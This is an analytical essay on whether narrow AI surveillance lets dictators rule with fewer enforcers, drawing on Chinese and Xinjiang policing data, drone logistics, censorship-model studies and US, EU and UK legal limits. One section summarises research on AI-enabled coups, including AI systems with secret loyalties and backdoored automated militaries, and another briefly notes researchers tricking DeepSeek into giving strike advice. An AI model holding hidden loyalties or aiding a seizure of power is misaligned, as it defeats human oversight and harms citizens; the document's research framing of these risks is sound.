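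In a simplified example, a ruler collects $1 billion a year and needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000. A rival offers to divide the whole sum among 1,000 people, which would give them $1 million each. But once in power the rival could choose any 1,000 of the 100,000, so a supporter who defects has only a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place, and the offer is worth $10,000 a year to him. The ruler can beat it by paying each supporter slightly more than that, or about $10 million in total, and keep the other $990 million. If he needed 50,000 supporters, he would have to pay them about $500 million.

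A smaller winning coalition means more concentrated power, but a smaller police force doesn't necessarily. A ruler can replace one constable out of 20,000, but he may not survive if the general who commands the capital's garrison defects. Software could therefore do half the work of the police without shrinking the coalition. If it stopped officers from acting together, it could also shrink the coalition without replacing any of them.

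### How China watches its people

Minxin Pei, a professor of government at Claremont McKenna College, argues that China's surveillance depends more on people than on machines. For his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), he pieced together the size of the system from yearbooks that local governments publish. These are his estimates:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Domestic secret police | 60,000–100,000 |
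| Uniformed police | About 2 million |
| General informants | 9.8–15.4 million |
| People on two surveillance blacklists | 7.3–12.7 million |

Most of the informants work without pay, and the figure leaves out specialised informants whom the police recruit. The secret police have only one agent for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, and they manage because others do the routine work. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei 2024) describes a unit of 24 officers in a district of Urumqi. Units like this investigate the main targets, break up religious meetings, arrest political suspects, and direct ordinary police stations, which watch everyone else on the lists.

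In 2008, informants in Miyi county told the secret police that teachers were using the internet to organise a strike. Software could probably find such a plan today if it had access to the messages. But Pei points out that people can wear masks, wrap their phones in foil, or turn on the television while they talk.

The Communist Party coordinates this system. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei explains that the party's political-legal committees set the security agenda each year and pass it down through local meetings. Universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies do some of the surveillance. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to one important target. If all 2 million police did nothing else, they could cover 400,000 people this way, at most 5.5 per cent of those on the blacklists. Pei thinks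 the system could be overwhelmed if another 1 per cent of the population began to protest.

Pei acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works, which makes it hard to show that people matter more than technology. Many of his local examples date from the 1990s and 2000s, before software could read messages well. They show that China used a great many people, but it may no longer need all of them. Pei also told The Diplomat (*The Sentinel State*, 2024) that combining labour with technology makes the surveillance more effective, so the two aren't simply alternatives.

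China also divides its towns and villages into small areas called grids. Pei's *Grid Management* counts more than a million, most with about 1,000 residents. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* puts full staffing at up to 1.4 million grid managers. Many of their tasks, such as pest control and handing out birth-control supplies, have little to do with politics. Mittelstaedt (2021), in *The grid management system in contemporary China*, sees the grids as an extension of existing local government.

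Grid managers' everyday work gives them reasons to knock on doors, though it would be wrong to count every one of them as a spy. They can also call on volunteers. Sixth Tone reports that Beijing's Dongcheng district had 589 grid units and some 120,000 volunteers, or about 200 for each unit.

### Hiring in Xinjiang

Xinjiang had some of the most intrusive surveillance software in China, and it also hired police on a huge scale. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* says the region recruited nearly 90,000 new officers and increased its public security budget by 356 per cent after riots in 2009. Much of the hiring came after Chen Quanguo became the region's party leader in 2016. In a later article for the Jamestown Foundation, Adrian Zenz and James Leibold estimated that the region was setting up 7,500 "convenience police stations", small posts spread through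 towns and villages. Each was meant to have six to 30 staff, and the government was advertising for about 12 assistant police per station.

The state also sent officials into people's homes. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that more than a million officials had spent a week living with families, mostly in the countryside, in December 2017. The authorities then told officials to stay for at least five days every two months. During these visits, officials asked families about their lives and political views, and taught them Mandarin and party doctrine. If a million officials each stayed for that minimum, the visits would take 30 million days a year, the work of about 136,000 full-time staff.

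Software could collect some of the answers these officials ask for, but it could not teach the lessons or recreate the fear of having an official at the dinner table. Police jobs also served a political purpose. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, found that assistant police jobs in Xinjiang offered high salaries and required little education, which attracted many applicants from ethnic minorities. They argue that this drew Uyghurs into policing their own people, and that employing them helped keep the region stable. A government that replaced these officers with cameras would save their wages but lose a way of buying their loyalty.

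### What remains when software does the watching

The police stations can be used to estimate how many people a ruler would still need if software did all the watching. The estimate makes these assumptions:

1. The 7,500 stations have 12 staff each, or 90,000 people. At 4.2 people per post, each station has about three on duty at a time.
2. One of the three watches screens and checks records, and software replaces that person. The other two stay, because sending one officer alone to make an arrest is dangerous.
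3. Camps and prisons need one guard on duty for every 20 detainees.
4. Every ten officers and guards need one administrator to pay them, supervise them and keep their records.

| Situation | Police | Guards | Administrators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stations, one million detainees | 63,000 | 210,000 | 27,300 | 300,300 |
| All stations, 10,000 detainees | 63,000 | 2,100 | 6,510 | 71,610 |
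| One station in ten, 10,000 detainees | 6,300 | 2,100 | 840 | 9,240 |

Software replaces 27,000 of the original 90,000 police, or 30 per cent. That is close to the share of Stasi work, roughly a third, that reading software might have taken over. Mass detention would require far more than 27,000 guards. In *Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz describes leaked documents that show special police with assault weapons in the camps and leaders demanding that guards readily open fire to stop escapes.

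The last row is the best case for the narrow claim. If police can use software to identify exactly whom to arrest and where to find them, the government can detain fewer people and officers can cover larger areas. The total falls to about one enforcer for every 2,700 of Xinjiang's roughly 25 million inhabitants. But only 1,500 police would be on duty at any time, in a region about the size of Iran. They could arrest organisers one by one, but they couldn't hold back large crowds in several cities at once.

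The estimate also leaves out soldiers, judges, and the technicians who repair the cameras. Even without them, 9,240 people is 46 times the 200 trusted guards in the earlier example.

### Watching the enforcers

Defenders of the claim reply that a ruler can use surveillance on his own forces. Xinjiang's authorities did this to some extent. Human Rights Watch found that the police app scored officials' work and let superiors check whether they had done their tasks. That makes it harder for an official to report a visit he never made.

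Officers are also easier to watch than the public, because there are fewer of them and their employer can choose their phones and knows where they should be. But at the monthly false-positive rate of 1 per cent used earlier, about 570 of 5,000 loyal senior officers would come under suspicion at least once in a year. Dismissing them all would damage the army and could give the others a reason to plot.

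In the earlier example of the guardianship dilemma, suppose watching the soldiers cuts the chance of a coup to a quarter at every army size. The safest army then grows from 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, and the ruler's total yearly risk falls from 8 to 4 per cent. He employs more enforcers because each one is less dangerous to him. Successful surveillance could therefore concentrate power without reducing the number of enforcers, contrary to what link 5 predicts.

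Surveillance works better against a plot than against a sudden refusal. Conspirators have to meet or send messages, which gives software something to find. The soldiers who held their fire in South Korea's parliament in 2024 didn't need to plan their refusal.

### When soldiers refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders. They can also overthrow the government, or stand aside while others do, if it treats them or their communities too badly. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) argues that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders, and that this limits what a commander can do.

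History only partly supports such confidence. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched and the East German forces didn't shoot. In Beijing in May of that year, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government jailed him and found other commanders, and its soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

A ruler with a very small force may have nobody else to send when some of its members refuse an order. If he has only 200 guards and 50 refuse, he loses a quarter of his protection.

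A ruler can make refusal less likely by choosing his enforcers carefully. Bahrain recruits many of its police abroad, so fewer of them have relatives in the crowd. Syria's Bashar al-Assad relied on elite units whose officers came largely from his own Alawite minority. These units helped him survive more than a decade of civil war, although he also needed Iranian and Russian forces. In late 2024 his army collapsed within two weeks of the start of a rebel offensive. Forces chosen this way may stay loyal for years, but a ruler can't be sure they will fight when he seems to be losing.

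### Whether drones can replace soldiers

Shame or having family in the crowd may keep a police officer from using force, but neither would stop a drone. It is unclear, though, whether a machine that uses force is still doing one bounded task, as the claim about narrow AI requires.

Some drones are narrow AI systems. A drone doesn't need a general understanding of the world to fly to a set of coordinates, find a particular vehicle or face, and explode. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The report didn't establish whether those drones had killed anyone on their own. A ruler could use narrow systems like these to kill known opponents and frighten many others.

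A ruler who relied on armed drones would still need people to run them. If he wanted 1,000 drones over a city at all times, and each had to land after half an hour, there would be 2,000 landings an hour. At five minutes of handling per landing, that would take 167 people at any moment, or about 700 working in shifts. Automatic charging docks would reduce that number, while repairs and loading weapons would add to it. These 700 technicians might do the work of several thousand soldiers, and they wouldn't have to see the people they were helping to kill.

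Drones are the defenders' best reply to the problem of people refusing orders, but drones still can't arrest or guard anyone. Controlling a city also requires telling a protest from a funeral, noticing that someone has surrendered, and adapting when people put up nets or jam the signal. Either people make those decisions, in which case the ruler still needs them, or the machines must be able to reason about situations nobody planned for, in which case they are no longer narrow AI.

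Drones also bring back the guardianship dilemma in another form, because a ruler who has replaced 20,000 soldiers with drones still has to trust everyone who can alter the drones' software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that an automated military could make coups more likely, since someone could take it over through political subversion, a hidden backdoor, an insider's instructions or a cyberattack.

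### Coups that need more capable AI

Much of the recent writing on how a few people could use AI to take over a country assumes systems far more capable than face recognition. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, deals with AI that is more broadly capable than humans and describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties. A small group could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development.

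Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, likewise imagines a small group using a huge AI workforce to take over a government without help from other people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of a company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next AI system.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a similar assumption in two essays from 2026. *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI* defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

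In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to object to. He proposes banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement. He also warns of an AI that infers intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available data. Part of this second warning is closer to the narrow claim, since analysing bulk data is a bounded task, but a government that used such an AI to learn what people think would still need someone to arrest them.

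These writers rely on such advanced systems, which supports the critics on link 6. If face matching and message reading were enough for a handful of people to rule alone, the argument that AI could enable coups wouldn't need artificial soldiers and strategists. But they mostly ask how a few people could seize power, sometimes in an established democracy. A dictator who already has an army and a party needs much less help to reduce his dependence on them, so their work gives critics little reason to reject link 5.

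Seizing power can also take fewer people than keeping it. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup by persuading other forces not to intervene. The plotters could then take over an existing civil service and police force. A small group that relied only on surveillance software would have to persuade those civil servants and police to keep working.

### The people who run the system

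A surveillance system also gives power to the people who operate it. They can remove a friend's name from a watchlist, add a rival's, or read the messages of the ruler's family. The ruler may not be able to tell whether a report of a plot is true or whether his security chief invented it to get rid of a competitor.

Vladimiro Montesinos, who in practice ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, secretly filmed himself bribing politicians and media owners. The tapes gave him a hold over the people in them, which helped keep Fujimori's government together. In September 2000 a television channel helped bring that government down by broadcasting a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he wouldn't stand, and he was out of office by the end of November.

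A small coalition is cheap only if its members are easy to replace, and specialists are particularly hard to replace. Suppose the ruler in the selectorate example still needs 1,000 supporters but has to choose them from the only 2,000 people who can run his surveillance system. A defector now has a one-in-two chance of a place in the rival's coalition, so the rival's offer of $1 million is worth $500,000 to him. The ruler has to pay $500 million in total, as much as he would pay 50,000 supporters from the larger selectorate.

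A ruler can divide the work so that no single official controls all of it. China splits domestic surveillance between the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of State Security and many other bodies, with party committees overseeing them. That didn't remove the danger entirely. Zhou Yongkang headed the party's central political-legal committee until 2012, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets. Dividing the system also makes records harder to combine and requires more staff, which reduces the savings that software was meant to bring.

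### Taxes and work

A ruler who could trust all his enforcers would still need money to pay them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explains why rich and powerful people have often had to share power. European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some of their wealth and political control because they feared unrest, which threatened their safety and disrupted industry. They also wanted healthy, educated workers, so they had a reason to support public schools and health care.

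Carvalho describes two ways AI could end this bargain. Human-level AI and humanoid robots could make workers unnecessary, so elites would lose any material interest in their welfare. AI surveillance could also suppress dissent, making unrest less of a threat even while elites still needed workers. He presents the collapse of democratic institutions as a worst case, not the likely outcome.

Narrow AI offers a ruler only surveillance. He might be able to stop workers from organising a strike, and the study of China's Golden Shield suggests that better surveillance can coincide with slower growth in welfare spending. But people can also work less hard, hide income or leave the country without organising. Software can identify a strike leader much more easily than it can prove that someone could have worked faster. If four million workers pay $12 billion in tax and their taxable output falls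 by a tenth, the ruler loses about $1.2 billion a year.

The need to bargain varies between countries. A ruler who lives on oil exports depends less on taxing citizens and can bring in foreign workers to run the wells. Surveillance would help such a ruler more than one whose income comes from millions of skilled employees. China is closer to the second case. Its local governments pay about 85 per cent of the cost of domestic security, and Pei expects a long economic slump to leave them with less money to clean and repair the cameras while creating more discontented people to watch.

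## What a ruler can learn from the data

A ruler who depends on workers and soldiers needs to know how angry they are, so that he can make concessions before they strike or mutiny. Their fear of him makes this hard to find out. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe argues that a dictator can't use force or money to learn whether his people really support him. The more they fear him, the less they will say that might displease him. Greater power therefore gives him more reason to be afraid, because he can't tell who is pretending. Wintrobe (2001) argues that because of this insecurity, a dictator can't rely on repression alone and also has to win some people's loyalty.

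Repression also hides public opinion from the ruler's opponents. In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse a mathematical model in which neither side can tell how popular a very repressive ruler is. He may call out his forces when there is no threat, or fail to when there is one. Elections with some genuine competition can ease this problem. But a ruler may also benefit from the ignorance, since opponents who don't know how many people agree with them may not dare to act.

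Surveillance software seems to offer a ruler a way to discover what people think without asking them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that gathering all information in one place, a handicap for dictatorships in the twentieth century, might become their main advantage.

### How fear changes the data

*Reputational Self-Censorship*, a paper on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, treats self-censorship as a weak form of preference falsification, in which people withhold their real views but don't express false ones. Software that measures opinion by reading posts gives inaccurate results when people withhold their views or express false ones.

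Suppose 1,000 people each write one post about the government, and those who are discontented either complain or write praise out of fear. The economy then gets worse, and the government jails some of its critics.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discontented people | 300 | 450 |
| Share of them who complain | 40% | 10% |
| Complaints | 120 | 45 |
| Discontent measured from posts | 12% | 4.5% |

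Measured discontent has fallen by more than half, even though real discontent has risen by half and the software classified every post correctly. If frightened people stayed silent instead of writing praise, the measured figure would still fall, from 14.6 to 7.6 per cent.

The ruler could correct the 4.5 per cent figure if he knew that only one discontented person in ten still complained, since 4.5 divided by 0.1 gives the true 45 per cent. If he assumed that 40 per cent of them still complained, as before, he would get about 11 per cent and conclude that people were happier than they used to be. Reading a million posts instead of 1,000 would measure the level of complaint more precisely, but it would not show how many discontented people stay silent.

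Fear also weakens software that looks for dissent, because the software learns from what people say. Here it would have 45 complaints to learn from, while the other 405 discontented people would have supplied examples of loyal speech. Suppose that in a crisis, when the ruler most needs the software, all 450 speak frankly, half of them in terms that were not in its examples. If it misses 10 per cent of familiar complaints and 50 per cent of new ones, it misses 135 of the 450, compared with four or five of the 45 before the crisis.

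### The spiral

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that machine learning could make a ruler's ignorance worse. Democratic governments learn about their mistakes from elections, newspapers and opposition parties. An authoritarian ruler has fewer such sources, so he may be tempted to rely on software. But he and his officials choose what the software should look for and how to interpret the results, so the software tends to repeat their own beliefs in the form of findings.

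A model trained on past arrests reproduces the prejudices of the police. Farrell and colleagues argue that these prejudices can then grow, because police make more arrests in the groups the model flags and those arrests become new training data. People affected in a democracy can protest and have some chance of getting the system changed, but in a dictatorship the officials who could change it often share the same prejudices.

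Farrell and colleagues also warn that using software to remove complaints quickly makes it harder for leaders to notice failed policies. A platform can avoid this by hiding a post from other users and keeping a copy for the government. But leaders still lose the information when people never write the post because they expect to be punished.

In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims". He thought the political scientist Eddie Yang had since produced real evidence for a similar idea.

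### A test on Chinese social media

Yang's study used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. He scored each post's political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company that he didn't name. This let him examine how well AI censored posts when its data came from people who were already censoring themselves.

Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the abstract of a conference paper, reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), attributes the larger drop during crises to people revealing their true preferences. According to Farrell, adding more Weibo posts made almost no difference, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly. Twitter users had written the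 kinds of things that Weibo users avoided.

The size of the drop matters as much as its direction. If the share of forbidden posts a model caught fell from 95 to 90 per cent, twice as many would get through, but the model would still stop nine out of ten. Yang's measure of sensitivity also came from a company's model, so it may miss whatever that model misses.

The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law is more doubtful about foreign data. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he points out that Weibo users invent puns and code words that people abroad don't use, so foreign posts can't fully make up for the missing domestic ones. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, which gives censors fewer examples of coded language to learn from. Companies still employ human reviewers for ambiguous posts.

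Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describe how text from democracies helps authoritarian governments to censor, and how censorship and propaganda influence AI built by companies in democracies. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, gives the example of Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopaedia with more than 27 million entries. The Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. A developer who collects encyclopaedia articles in Chinese will therefore get about 20 government-approved entries for each one from Wikipedia.

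### Models that have read foreign text

Large language models are trained on a huge range of text before anyone uses them for censorship. If Twitter posts helped in Yang's experiment, this broader training should also reduce the blind spot.

In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a Chinese censorship system built on a language model. One example used the saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", about followers who desert a man once he loses power. A filter looking for banned words would probably miss the political meaning. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, said such a model would "significantly improve the efficiency and granularity" of control. The leak is evidence that somebody was trying to build such a system, but it does not show how well the system worked.

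A study in Nature, described in Fortune (2026), found that Chinese state-controlled media enters the training data of language models and can influence their answers about China. A ruler who asked such a model what his citizens believed might get an answer shaped by his own propaganda.

Fortune also reports a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on content. Leading American models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise a government that restricted political speech as one in a freer country. But a model that refuses to write criticism, such as a satire about a king, may still be very good at recognising it.

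Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* describes a test in which researchers put Chinese workers' questions to several chatbots. With some trickery, they got strike advice from the Chinese model DeepSeek that Western models couldn't give. DeepSeek had learned how Chinese labour disputes work despite being developed under censorship.

Some of the censorship is also done by a filter separate from the model. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), that she once asked DeepSeek which section of the Great Wall her relatives should visit. When Mao Zedong came up, the application deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices. A government with its own copy of the model could run it without that filter.

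Yang's result is therefore better evidence about censors trained mainly on domestic posts than about current language models. A fairer test would give a current model the posts from a real crisis, such as the protests of November 2022, and count how many it missed, which none of these later tests did.

### Officials who change the numbers

Information also has to pass through officials, who may change a figure if their careers depend on it. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that companies selling surveillance software have reasons to exaggerate its reliability.

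Air pollution in China is a well-documented example because the air can be measured independently of what officials report. The central government judged cities partly on air quality, but local officials controlled the readings. In 2012 the central government began installing monitors that sent readings to Beijing automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) compared the figures just before and after each city switched. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The air hadn't suddenly become dirtier, so the earlier reports must have been too low.

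Automation made the readings harder to falsify, but officials still found a way, and it took people outside the city to catch them. In 2016 staff of an environmental bureau in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the air inlets of monitoring equipment. The national monitoring centre noticed the strange readings, and a court jailed the culprits for damaging a computer information system.

A disease outbreak is harder to check from a distance. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting infectious diseases. Farrell and colleagues describe how officials in Wuhan failed to use it when covid appeared in late 2019 and kept announcing no new cases until important local political meetings had ended.

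On 30 December 2019, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private chat group about a SARS-like illness. Screenshots spread, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. The local authorities had an accurate warning within days, but they treated it as a threat to order. Collecting more private messages wouldn't have helped Beijing if the people reading them had responded in the same way.

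### Records that don't depend on honesty

Defenders of the surveillance argument reply that a ruler can avoid both problems. A phone reveals its location even if its owner praises the government, and a shop's payment terminal records a purchase without a report from a local official. Margaret Roberts, Yang's co-author, told Truex that AI may make governments less reliant on human watchers, who can have interests of their own.

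Private messages reveal what people hide in public only while people trust them. In September 2025 a broadcast microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a user of the Chinese app WeChat who joked about the conversation in a message to a colleague. The message vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. People who notice such blocking have good reason to be less frank next time. A ruler could read messages without blocking any, but that would weaken the fear that keeps people quiet.

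Defenders can also argue that a ruler needs to find organisers, not understand public opinion. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left much harsh criticism online and concentrated on posts that could lead people to act together, even when those posts supported the government. A reader commenting on Farrell's essay noted that the Communist Party had stayed in power since 1949 without especially reliable data on what people thought.

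Location records work well for this narrower task if the police already have a suspect. Suppose a city has one million people, and each spends every evening at one of 1,000 places chosen at random. Over 100 evenings, the chance that a particular stranger is in the same place as the suspect at least four times is about 3.6 in a million. Only about four strangers in the city would be near him that often by coincidence, so most of the people who were would be people he knew.

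Without a suspect, the police would have to compare every pair of residents. There are about 500 billion pairs, and about 1.8 million of them would share four evenings by coincidence. Real people also live and work near one another, which creates many more false leads. Even when people did meet, their location records may not show why, since a weekly card game and a strike committee can leave identical records.

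### How many, and who

Surveillance can show a ruler much of what people have done, including where they went, whom they met, what they bought and what they wrote when they felt safe. It can't directly record what they would do if protest became safe. A ruler can therefore break up one group after another and still be surprised when people who have never belonged to any group join mass protests.

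A ruler can estimate how many people hold a sensitive opinion if he gives up the chance to identify them. One method is the list experiment, in which researchers show half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list with a sensitive one added, such as a statement of support for the ruling party. Each person reports only how many statements he agrees with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which respondents do.

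Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of people routinely say they support the government, but the list experiments put support for the party at 50 to 70 per cent. The experiments also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

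A government could run the same survey without any AI and learn that many people were hiding their views, but it wouldn't know whom to arrest. If it used phone records or writing style to work out who had given which answer, respondents who discovered this would go back to saying they supported the party.

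## Laws, courts and companies as limits in democracies

Rulers who struggle to learn what people think mostly govern countries where no court can overrule them. Democracies buy many of the same surveillance tools, but their judges can stop a programme and companies can refuse to supply it. If such limits hold in a country, cheap cameras should not lead to rule by a few there.

### Six systems compared

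Sania and colleagues looked for features that help AI systems serve authoritarian practices, and expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies. They followed six systems through ten stages, from the first idea through purchase, testing and launch to their current state. Their sources included audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and news investigations. At each stage they noted anything that helped with one of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or acting against people in advance.

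| System | Who uses it | A feature that makes abuse easier | State when studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock number-plate cameras | US police, businesses and residents' associations | Private owners face weaker oversight than police | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | 13 UK police forces | Operators have wide discretion | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam's welfare office | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Dismantled |
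| Lavender | Israeli military | Analysts can defer to the software | Reportedly out of use |
| Xinjiang platform | Chinese police | Combines police, medical and utility records | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow metro and police | Police reuse a payment system | Expanding |

The features appeared in both kinds of country. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities and connect to national police databases, some of which are out of date. Officers have to log a reason for each search, but many reasons are too vague for an auditor to check. Federal agencies have also gotten around state laws through informal arrangements with camera owners and local police.

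Nobody controls the whole Flock network, so a ruler couldn't take it over by replacing one minister. But Sania and colleagues point out that the lack of central control also makes the network hard to dismantle. In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state found in an audit that Flock had let the federal border agency search the state's data, contrary to state law. Flock paused its federal pilot programmes, and Evanston, near Chicago, ended its contract, though drivers from Evanston can still pass Flock cameras in neighbouring towns.

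SlimmeCheck was the only system that officials formally dismantled. It scored welfare applications to decide which to investigate for fraud. Early tests showed a bias against foreigners, which the developers tried to correct. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports, the corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often in a live trial and did no better than caseworkers. The city had test results to justify stopping, and nobody's hold on power depended on the software. Police forces don't usually publish comparable results before they expand a system.

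The study records whether a feature is present, not how much harm it does. Both Flock and the Xinjiang platform combine many databases, but only Xinjiang's police used theirs to send people to camps. Sania and colleagues left the study of features that reduce harm to later work, so their results can't show that institutions make no difference. All six systems had at least reached a trial, so the sample leaves out any that a democracy rejected before that stage. San Francisco, for example, banned its police from using face recognition in 2019.

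### What the US government can buy

Police in the United States usually need a warrant to search a home or open a letter. Under the third-party doctrine, the Constitution protects information much less once a person has given it to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer had no constitutional protection for his bank's records of his account. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials.

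The court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires a warrant when police obtain seven days or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But that case was about police compelling a company to hand over records, and federal agencies have argued that it doesn't apply when they buy location data collected by phone apps from brokers. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had used such data without following privacy rules.

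A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence observed in a report declassified in 2023 that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, but that phones have the same effect. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't pass it. In 2026 Amodei still described buying such data and analyzing it in bulk as legal.

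When the court decided *Miller* and *Smith*, the government didn't have enough staff to read everyone's records, so the law had less need to forbid it. In a 2012 case about a tracking device on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani measured that practical protection in dollars. They estimated that a team secretly following a suspect by car cost $275 an hour, while a satellite tracker left in place for 28 days cost 36 cents an hour. At those rates, following 1,000 people around the clock for 28 days would cost about $185 million with cars and $242,000 with trackers. They suggested that courts should treat a tenfold fall in cost as a sign that a method invades privacy. The fall from cars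 to trackers is more than 700-fold, not counting any savings from using software to analyze the results.

### Immigration enforcement

US immigration agencies show how a government can combine these tools. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract worth about $30 million with the data company Palantir. The contract record describes a system to help choose whom to deport and to track who has left the country. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, published in January 2026, includes Mobile Fortify, an app that compares photographs taken in the street with government records. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that month that officers had used it more than 100,000 times.

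Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told the committee that officers could trust the app's match over a birth certificate. If officers do this, a wrongly matched citizen may not be able to correct the mistake on the spot. The pictures include citizens, although ICE's task is to find people without a right to stay.

A court can stop government agencies from sharing personal data, but its ruling may come after some of the data has been shared. ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 it received about 47,000. That November a federal judge blocked further sharing, finding that the IRS had broken a confidentiality law. ICE had already held the 47,000 addresses for three months.

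As in Xinjiang, the government hired more enforcers while buying more software, rather than using software to manage with fewer people. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that ICE had grown from 10,000 to 22,000 officers and agents in under a year. This counts against link 5, at least while a government is trying to arrest far more people than before.

### Europe's ban and Britain's patchwork

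The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

1. finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
3. finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

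A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority then has to approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The ban has been in force since February 2025.

The Act is more permissive about searching recorded footage than about live identification, and most of its rules on recorded footage won't apply until December 2027 because the EU has postponed them. A government could make extensive use of recordings to punish protesters afterwards, as Moscow's police have. The Act also exempts national security, but not ordinary policing. Sania and colleagues note that Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts both the police and the intelligence services.

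In March 2025, weeks after the EU's limits took effect, Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Those people risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Critics argued that live identification would break the AI Act, because attending a march falls far below the Act's threshold of a crime that carries four years in prison. The Act's ban on live identification might not have stopped police from matching photographs later.

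The Budapest march went ahead in June with a crowd that organisers put at well over 100,000. The police later said they wouldn't act against people who had attended. The city's mayor had backed the march, and fining so many people would have taken a great deal of work, so the EU's law doesn't fully explain the police's decision. But if the police could easily have sent automatic fines, as Iran's police do with warnings to drivers, the size of the crowd would have protected people less.

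Britain has no act of parliament written for live facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers, human rights law, data protection law and official guidance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom over whom to put on the watchlist and where to send the cameras. Forces rewrote their policies and kept using the technology, and the Metropolitan Police has since won a case over its own use of it. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework, and the following month it announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from ten to 50.

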